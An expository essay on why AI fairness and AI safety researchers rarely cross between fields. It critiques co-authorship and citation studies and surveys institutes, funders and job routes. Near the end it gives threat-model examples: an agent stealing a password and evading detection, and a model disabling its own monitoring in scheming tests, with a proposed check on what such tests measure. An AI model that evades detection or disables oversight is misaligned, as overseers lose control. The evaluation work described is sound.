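Fairness research has exact definitions, such as demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. It is harder to decide what they should apply to, for example, which causal paths are fair. Safety researchers face the same difficulty when they specify a user's utility or choose which parts of the world an agent shouldn't try to influence.

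The complaint is stronger against broader aims, such as preventing the concentration of power, which can't easily be turned into a training objective. But many ethics proposals were never meant to be training objectives. "Stochastic Parrots" asked companies to disclose their training data, and an inspector doesn't need a formula for justice to check whether a company has done so.

A second reason for not recruiting is the belief that extinction outweighs every other harm. With eight billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, even without counting future generations. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) defends the more modest principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. Price treats the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in ten million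 flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species.

This principle justifies having some people work on extinction risk, but it doesn't show that any particular person should, because that depends on how much difference they would make. If one more researcher lowered the risk by one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the expected benefit would fall from 8,000 lives to 0.008, and nobody can measure which figure is closer to the truth. A fairness researcher whose audit leads a city to withdraw a faulty system can at least see what the work achieved. Price argues that good regulation has to deal with both short-term and long-term risks.

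Present harms may also make later catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity. For example, if recommender systems leave a country too divided to respond to a pandemic, research on polarisation is also research on catastrophic risk. The paper gives safety researchers a reason to take an interest in this work, but it doesn't help them rank it because it suggests possible mechanisms without estimating how large their effects are.

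Safety researchers don't all hold the stronger belief either. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes an "orthodox" group who see climate change, war and the future of democracy as insignificant compared with AI, but he thinks a large fraction of working safety researchers belong to a "reform" group. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 surveyed experts each chose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Choosing at random would have given each risk 12.5%. The five-year limit may have put some people off choosing extinction, but the answers don't suggest that the field agrees on a single main danger.

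### Rejecting the risk, the framing, the institutions or the label

A fairness researcher who turns down a safety job may still accept much of what safety researchers believe. What might change the fairness researcher's mind depends on their objection.

| What they reject | What they may still accept | What might change their mind |
|---|---|---|
| The risk: AI will not escape human control | Safety work on other harms | Evidence of capable systems that resist control |
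| The framing: the danger is mainly a technical fault in the AI | That AI could cause a catastrophe | Research that also studies companies and users |
| The institutions: certain companies and funders | The risk and the technical methods | An independent post or a different funder |
| The label "AI safety" | The same work under another name | Perhaps nothing, and they may not need to |

Robinson doubted the predictions of doom when he joined OpenAI, so such doubts don't always keep people out. Lazar and Nelson object mainly to the framing. Gebru and Torres reject the institutions and the ideas behind them. Another impressive result from a leading AI company is therefore unlikely to win them over, and might confirm their fear that power is becoming more concentrated. Raji has advised safety institutes while still studying accountability, which suggests that a researcher can contribute without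 first settling all these disagreements.

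## How deep is the divide, and does it stop people from crossing?

AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly write papers with people from their own field, and their papers rarely discuss the other field. Two large studies of published papers support this, although the most striking figure exaggerates the separation. The studies don't follow researchers over time, so they can't show whether the divide stops people from moving between the fields.

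### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES and the main machine learning conferences. They searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers.

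They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that were safety keywords, so 1 means pure safety and 0 means pure ethics. They scored authors the same way, by combining their papers. Then they drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

They report that 83.1% of links join people in the same field. Among links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers is 68.2%.

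The overall figure is higher than the other two because a link between the fields lowers both fields' percentages but counts only once in the total. For every such link, the percentages imply 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14 links within ethics. The overall share is then

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831.

This matches the reported figure exactly, so the calculation includes only two kinds of author. The same formula reproduces all ten sets of percentages in the paper, which rules out coincidence. Yet Roytburg and Miller themselves count 51.0% of the authors in the network as mixed, 27.0% as pure safety and 22.0% as pure ethics.

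Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted links to mixed authors. If they had left those links out, the figure should have been 100% rather than 83.1%. Co-authors share their paper's keywords, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written any paper in the dataset together. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably assigned each mixed author to the nearer field. If so, they are wrong to describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on one field, since many of those people have published on both. They have put their code and data online, so anyone could recalculate the figure with mixed authors as a third group.

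With 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, random pairing would put about 50% of links within a field (0.551² + 0.449²), and the observed share is much higher.

But 50% is too low a baseline, because a joint paper influences the labels of everyone who wrote it. Suppose that every author writes three papers, that a coin flip decides each paper's field, and that authors belong to the field of most of their papers. Two people who write a safety paper together will each count as safety researchers unless both of their other papers are about ethics. Each therefore has a 3/4 chance of counting as a safety researcher. The chance that they get the same label is

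(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%,

even though nobody in this example prefers either field. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling labels among authors, which doesn't correct for this. Shuffling the papers' labels and then recalculating the authors' would be a better test. A real preference for colleagues in the same field would probably survive it, but the gap would be smaller than the one between 83% and 50%.

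The keywords also exaggerate how many people work in both fields. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could easily appear in an audit of a hiring tool. Overall, 9.5% of papers are mixed. At that rate, someone who wrote four papers in a single field would have a 33% chance of writing at least one mixed paper and so counting as a mixed author. So we can't conclude that half of these authors have crossed between the fields.

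Roytburg and Miller built a second network that links papers with an author in common. In it, 71.2% of links stay within a field. Of the links that involve a safety paper, fewer than half (46.5%) lead to another safety paper, and the rest lead to an ethics paper. Safety papers do cluster together, since random linking would put the safety-to-safety share at about 33%. But each link between the fields comes from a person who has published in both, at least according to the keywords, and such people are evidently not rare.

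### Does the connection depend on a few people?

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. They conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a small elite and would be fragile without it.

With shuffled labels, the top 1% of authors still carried 52.9% of the chains. The top 5% carried 88.1% with the real labels and 86.4% with shuffled ones. Most of the concentration therefore exists because a few people write with many others, regardless of whether they work on safety or ethics. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1%'s share to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels.

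The evidence on distance is better. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6% for two safety researchers but only 15.0% for two ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of a given ethics researcher. Much of the distance seems to come from ethics being a loosely connected field, whose members work in law, philosophy and social science as well as computing.

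### Do the fields discuss each other?

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied how papers discuss the other field rather than who wrote them. They gathered 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score each one from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. Integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

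| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Of all papers, 95.4% show disengagement. Another 72 papers show compartmentalized coexistence, 59 show critical bridging and 32 show radical confrontation. Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples of confrontation include Raji and colleagues' paper on AI systems that don't work and Gebru and Torres's critique of the movements behind AGI. Safety papers are more likely than ethics papers to refer to the other field (40% against 25%), but usually only in passing.

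The fields meet most directly over value alignment. About 31% of bridging papers and about 31% of confronting papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. A bridging paper might use a reward model to explore whose values a system should follow, while a confronting paper might argue that people's conflicting values cannot be combined into a single target.

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when someone attacks it or its inputs change. It is a topic of 20% of disengaged papers, but of none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confronting ones.

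That contrast follows partly from the scoring rules. Under the language model's instructions, using the other field's methods or topics does not in itself count as engagement, and a technical paper that merely combines a fairness metric with a robustness technique gets a low integration score. The paper on unfair predictions from fair labels, which safety and fairness researchers wrote together, would probably count as disengaged because it is about loss functions rather than relations between the fields. The 95.4% therefore measures how seldom papers discuss the other field, and researchers can share a great deal without doing that.

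The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if persuaded, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures are weaker evidence of reliability than they look, because the researchers were no longer judging independently of the model.

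The other 100 papers in the check were a random sample of those the model had classified as disengaged. Even if the model was right about all 100, it could have misclassified up to about 3% of the rest. That would be roughly 100 papers, a large number compared with the 163 in the rare modes. The study also excludes "sociotechnical AI safety", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call a natural candidate for bridging.

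### Why neither study measures crossing

Co-authorship between the two fields doesn't show how many people move between them. A group of 100 fairness researchers could write only with one another until 2023, when 20 of them take safety jobs and start writing only with safety colleagues. Every co-author link in any given year would stay within one field, even though a fifth of the group had crossed. Researchers can also write across fields without moving, as Chiappa has with Carey and Everitt, so even a large number of joint papers wouldn't show that anyone had moved.

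Roytburg and Miller combine all of an author's papers from six years into one score, so someone who moved from fairness to safety looks the same as someone who moved the other way or worked on both throughout. People like Robinson, who left accountability research to write a company's safety reports, may not appear in conference data.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify papers and don't track researchers' careers. They find that the language of safety and ethics papers has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Ethics researchers moving into safety could have caused this, but so could safety researchers taking up new topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

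### Hostility, skills, venues or specialisation?

The separation is real even if nobody has measured its effect on careers, and there are at least four possible reasons for it.

Hostility is the most visible possible cause. It clearly matters to some of the well-known critics who have explained why they stay away, but it is rare in print, with fewer than one in 60 ethics papers confronting AI safety. Researchers may be more hostile on social media, which neither study covers, and a few bitter arguments there could put off many people who never write about them. Still, if hostility were the main cause, we would expect more papers to argue with the other field and fewer to ignore it.

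The evidence for a difference in skills is stronger. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences based on their titles and abstracts. They found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, and the two sets of papers used very different methods and evidence.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
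| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

A researcher who interviews people affected by welfare software would need new methods for most of this safety work, or would have to persuade safety researchers to value interviews, which may be difficult. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They found that technical researchers tended to value research on people less than their colleagues did, and collaborated less across disciplines. Even researchers who wanted to study people often lacked the time, money or access to participants. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together,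 so their sample probably underrepresents people with no interest in the other field.

But the skills gap can't be the only thing that keeps researchers from crossing. More than two thirds of ethics papers already use automated metrics, so many fairness researchers could start evaluating language models for safety with the skills they already have. Causal inference researchers have even less to learn if they want to work on influence diagrams.

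Separate venues only partly explain the divide. Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences, and only 63 appeared at FAccT, AIES and a smaller ethics conference. Safety researchers therefore rarely publish at fairness researchers' own meetings. But 65.8% of ethics papers also appeared at the machine learning and language conferences, about 2,800 papers compared with roughly 2,100 on safety. Many fairness researchers therefore go to the same meetings as safety researchers and could talk to them there.

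Conference papers are also an incomplete record of safety research. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with biological risk, scheming, dangerous capabilities or keeping control of untrustworthy models. The more likely reason is that much of this work appears in company reports and online forums, so someone who moved from fairness into that kind of research could disappear from the data. Silva and Oduro instead take the low number as a sign that the field neglects the catastrophes it warns about.

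The divide may just reflect ordinary specialisation. Most researchers stay with the subject they trained in, and most papers don't discuss the neighbouring field. Neither bibliometric study compares these fields with another pair, such as computer vision and robotics, so we don't know whether 95.4% disengagement is unusual.

Researchers can't always choose their specialism freely, because a field's scope determines whose work belongs in it. Silva and Oduro found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and that none named Black communities. They argue that AI safety counts harm as catastrophic only when it threatens the people the field regards as representing humanity. They acknowledge that the low counts result partly from their definitions, which placed most research on social bias under ethics. But they also checked the wording of 254 papers about race, regardless of category,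 and only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Whatever the reason, a researcher who studies racial harm would have to change subject to join most of the safety research at these conferences.

Specialisation and different methods probably explain most of the separation. Neither requires hostility, and both are consistent with the many papers that don't mention the other field. They are also consistent with publication trends. Between 2020 and 2025, safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Ethics evidently didn't lose most of its researchers to safety, though these totals don't show how many switched fields.

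### A study that could measure crossing

To find out whether the divide stops people, researchers would have to follow the same individuals for years, including those who never move. A study could work like this:

1. Choose everyone who published at least two fairness papers between, say, 2018 and 2020. The choice must depend only on those early papers. Picking the authors whom Roytburg and Miller label pure ethics would exclude the people who later wrote about safety.
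2. Choose comparison groups of a similar age and seniority, for example from causal inference and computer vision. Safety has grown so fast that some people from every field will have joined it.
3. Put each person's later papers in order, along with preprints, company reports and forum posts. People who don't know the author's name or history should judge the topics, because keywords are too crude.
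4. Record jobs separately, using CVs and affiliations. A fellow on a safety programme may still list a university, and a fairness researcher at an AI company may still be working on fairness.
5. Decide in advance what counts as crossing. It might be a safety job, or two years in which at least half of a person's work is about safety. The researchers should repeat the analysis with narrow and broad definitions of safety.

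The main result would be the rate of crossing in each year:

people who first cross that year / people still being followed who have not yet crossed.

People who stop publishing make it harder to estimate how many researchers have crossed. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 10 are known to have crossed and 30 have disappeared from the record. The true share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, so anyone estimating it would need to look for the missing 30 rather than assume they stayed in fairness.

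Comparing how often causal inference and fairness researchers cross into AI safety would help to separate the explanations, because causal inference researchers have had no comparable public quarrel with the field. If fairness researchers with similar technical skills cross just as often, hostility probably isn't keeping many people out. If they cross less often, the gap could come from hostility, from a stronger attachment to their subject or from employers who turn them down. Interviews and job application records could help to tell these apart, as could checking whether the gap widened after the dispute over the pause letter in March 2023.

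The study would need about 430 people in each group if 5% of fairness researchers and 10% of a comparison group cross within five years. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Someone could do a rough first version with existing conference data by sorting each author's papers by date. Finding out about jobs would take much longer, and finding out why people stayed would require asking them.

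## Which routes are open now, and what does each require?

In late 2026, government safety institutes are more interested in fairness researchers' methods than in fairness itself. The British institute hires people who can run careful experiments on how chatbots affect users, but it does not focus on bias. The American institute concentrates on threats to national security. Canada's institute is the most welcoming and still funds work on social bias. Causal inference researchers have an easier time because no government has objected to their subject.

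### Government institutes

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, gave the AI Security Institute its present name on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's priorities as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

It is unclear how much this changed. Ten days later, in a statement published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the name reflected priorities the team had always had. But in a letter to a parliamentary committee the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote that "this change" brought the institute into line with what the public expected of it. In both, he directed work on bias outside the institute, to a government scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and to AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI safely.

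The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) cites a *Wired* report that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". In the earlier agreement, it had encouraged them to look for discrimination in models' output. Safety researchers had as much reason as fairness researchers to feel unwelcome, since NIST dropped both fields' terms.

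In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the US Department of Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The next month, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The guide lists fairness among the features of trustworthy AI. The instruction doesn't mention fairness by name, so fairness could remain on that list after the revision, which is still in progress.

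The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It also reported that officials had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. An outsider who values independence and open publication would have good reason to hesitate before joining.

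People can contribute without joining, though. On 24 November the centre published a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI, and uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. Uplift is a causal effect, so causal inference researchers are well placed to comment.

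Canada's institute takes a broader view of safety. Its grant programme, run by the research organisation CIFAR, covers both short-term and long-term risks. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* includes bias and discrimination among the short-term ones. But the programme won't fund research on AI's energy use, a concern that "Stochastic Parrots" raised.

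The programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). In March 2026 it gave just over C$1 million to eight projects from the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). One of these projects combines causal inference and fairness. Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin, at the University of Toronto, plan to build causal reasoning and knowledge of social institutions into language models so that they rely less on correlations that reproduce social biases.

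### Who pays for safety research

American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so many safety organisations depend on private donors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that these donors often have strong ties to effective altruism. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. This makes Transformer's criticism of these donors more credible, because it has a reason to go easy on them.

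Researchers can take alignment grants without leaving a university. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists about $14.5 million in grants recommended in April 2022. The list includes David Blei at Columbia and Victor Veitch at Chicago, who have both published on causal inference. Because the grants were for alignment, a causal researcher who applies for similar money has to explain how the work would make AI systems safer.

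Britain's institute leads a fund called the Alignment Project, whose backers include governments, charities and AI companies. Its 2025 call for applications sought experts who "may have never considered this topic before". The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose among them:

1. More than 800 applicants, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, sent in proposals.
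2. The institute assessed these for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101.
3. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants to improve their plans and budgets.
4. Expert reviewers and a board chose 60.

At most 7.5% of applicants succeeded, but about 59% of those on the shortlist did. The fund had £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. Some of the money went to established researchers from other fields, such as the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. This is an encouraging precedent for causal theorists, who could also apply existing tools to a new problem.

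The fund is now closed. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 but that the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Public support for fairness research has moved or narrowed, depending on the country. Britain sends the research to a separate scheme, Canada includes some of it in safety, and the American government has told its standards agency to drop some of the field's vocabulary. These decisions cover only what particular agencies work on, so measuring the overall change in public funding for fairness research would also require grant records from research councils and universities.

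### Training programmes and personal networks

Many newcomers start with a training programme such as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that getting in is nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. An applicant's chances probably depend partly on whether a mentor works on something close to their interests. A causal statistician may find a match in interpretability, where researchers use mediation analysis, but someone who interviews welfare claimants may have more trouble finding one.

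Being known in the field also helps. Alex Altair, an independent safety researcher who had recently assessed applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone familiar is "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. Similarly, to become a member of the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on a related site. A job in alignment isn't enough. A fairness researcher with ten years of papers at FAccT could therefore still be unknown in AI safety.

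Altair's reason is understandable, since checking a stranger's work takes time that a small team may not have. But the habit favours people who already live in Berkeley or London and share friends with safety researchers. It can also lower the quality of research. Transformer reports that language-processing researchers complain about newcomers to interpretability who rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. Transformer's evidence comes mainly from interviews, so it shows the preference exists but not how often a qualified outsider misses out on a job because of it.

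Outsiders can get around some of this by writing a paper with someone safety researchers already trust, as Ashurst and Chiappa did with Carey and Everitt. They can also apply to open calls with published criteria, such as the Alignment Project's.

### What employers ask for

The British institute's recent job advertisements show that it still studies AI's effects on people. Its Human Influence team works on persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and people's relationships with chatbots. The AI Security Institute's *Research Assistant*, a six-month post on this team that closed to applications in June 2026, required:

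- a bachelor's degree in a relevant field
- knowledge of how developers train and test leading models
- experience of running experiments on people
- advanced statistics, such as multilevel models
- strong programming in Python or R
- an interest in AI's effects on society.

Experience with reinforcement learning or fine-tuning was desirable but not essential. Many causal inference and quantitative fairness researchers would already meet most of the requirements.

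The AI Security Institute's Societal Impacts team studies crime, trust in information and psychological wellbeing. Its *Research Engineer* role required applicants to be able to write software that others can maintain and expand, and to have experience in data engineering, machine learning engineering or web development. Specializing in social science was desirable but not required. A fairness researcher who mainly does interviews would have struggled to qualify. Neither advertisement lists bias or discrimination among the team's research topics.

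The AI Security Institute has also advertised for people to model in detail how a loss-of-control disaster could happen, including the "causal structure". Causal researchers would have the right way of thinking for this work but might need to learn how a cyberattack works.

Technical safety jobs in companies and nonprofits usually require more experience with machine learning. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, cites a rough test from Google DeepMind: an applicant for a research engineering job should be able to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. This test probably reveals less about an applicant now that AI agents can do much of the programming. According to the guide, exceptionally talented people have moved in from other quantitative fields, sometimes in under a year.

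Theoretical work needs less programming, but there are fewer jobs. The guide lists the Causal Incentives Working Group among the places that do this research. According to the guide, most junior theoretical positions are probably in universities. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was willing to hire people with no research background. It looked for creativity, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, experience of proving theorems or formalising concepts, and serious thought about alignment, which may be the only one of these that a causal theorist lacks.

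Fairness and accountability researchers should also ask a company what it will let them publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. Staff learned to avoid projects they didn't expect to get approved. This kind of review is a bigger problem for a researcher who looks for faults in deployed systems than for one who designs training methods.

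### Meeting places and graduate training

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which deliberately covers both safety and ethics, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Fairness researchers can meet possible collaborators at such a conference before deciding whether to change jobs or topics. They can also present safety work at FAccT, which now invites sociotechnical approaches to safety.

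Graduate training could bring the fields together earlier. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) associates a different danger with each of three fields: extinction with AI safety, inequity with fair machine learning, and accidents with the study of autonomous systems that work alongside people. All three fields widen the usual technical view of a system, but researchers may still leave out something important. For instance, a fairness researcher might treat lending and pretrial detention as the same prediction problem, although banks and courts work very differently.

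Andrus and colleagues suggest that researchers ask five questions before they start:

1. Is a technical solution worth designing?
2. How will it change the social setting?
3. Can mathematics capture the properties people want?
4. Do the tools suit this setting?
5. Does the analysis include everyone who matters?

Andrus and colleagues doubt that lectures on ethics or law will teach students to answer these questions. They recommend "clinical" training, modelled on medical and legal clinics, in which a professor supervises students' long-term work with clients. A student could help a hospital decide whether to use a chatbot, and would learn how staff behave when it fails. This would give safety students the contact with real institutions that Raji and Dobbe found lacking. But Andrus and colleagues left the details to future work and did not test whether clinics produce better researchers.

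### Which skills transfer?

Someone who already has a research career can learn through a first project instead. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who disagree about AI's risks still want many of the same outcomes, and proposes sociotechnical directions for safety research. Its 14 contributors include well-known safety researchers such as Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, so a newcomer can cite it as evidence that some of the field wants this work.

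The table pairs each strength with a small related project. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, and by what steps.

| Background | What transfers | What is usually missing | First project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | Identification: working out which effects data can reveal | Threat models | Draw the causal graph of one loss-of-control scenario and find the links that tests could measure |
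| Causal inference | Experimental design | Practical knowledge of large models | Estimate uplift when some of the control group used AI anyway |
| Fairness | Auditing | Training large models | Repeat a safety test in several varieties of English |
| Fairness | Checking the validity of measures | Reinforcement learning and threat models | Check whether a test for scheming measures a model's goals |

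The first project matters because evaluators often test the steps of a disaster separately. Suppose an AI agent has to steal a password and then avoid detection. Each step succeeds 90% of the time at the half of companies with weak security, and 10% of the time at the half with strong security. Each step therefore succeeds half the time overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a 25% chance of completing both. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41%, because weak security makes both steps easier. Causal researchers are trained to look for common causes like this one.

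The uplift project uses another standard tool, which corrects for volunteers who don't follow their group's rules. Suppose that 30% of volunteers can complete a difficult task with a search engine alone and 45% can with an AI model, so the true uplift is 15 percentage points. If a fifth of the control group secretly use a model, that group's success rate rises to 33%, and the measured uplift is only 12 points. Dividing 12 by 0.8, the difference between the two groups' rates of AI use, recovers the 15. This correction assumes that being assigned to a group affects success only through the use of AI, and that the volunteers who broke the rules would benefit as much as the others. Without the correction, evaluators would underestimate how much the model could help someone do harm.

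For the third project, fairness researchers can build on their studies of dialect. Smith and five colleagues at Berkeley compared ChatGPT's responses to ten varieties of English. Responses to varieties other than standard American and British English were 9% worse for comprehension and 25% worse for demeaning content. An auditor could translate a set of harmful requests into the same varieties and measure how often a model refuses them. The auditor could also include harmless requests, because if the model misunderstands more of those in the nonstandard varieties, a fall in refusals may come from poor comprehension rather than weak safety training.

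The fourth project responds to a criticism of research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. Transformer quotes researchers who warn that a close-knit group worried about rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour, as scientists teaching apes language did 50 years ago. Suppose a model disables its own monitoring after a prompt tells it to achieve a goal no matter what. It may have a goal of its own, or it may be following the prompt. A fairness researcher could vary the wording, remove the instruction and ask people who don't know the hypothesis to classify the results. If the model stops disabling the monitoring once the instruction is gone, the original test mainly measured obedience. Such obedience could still be dangerous, but it would need a different remedy.
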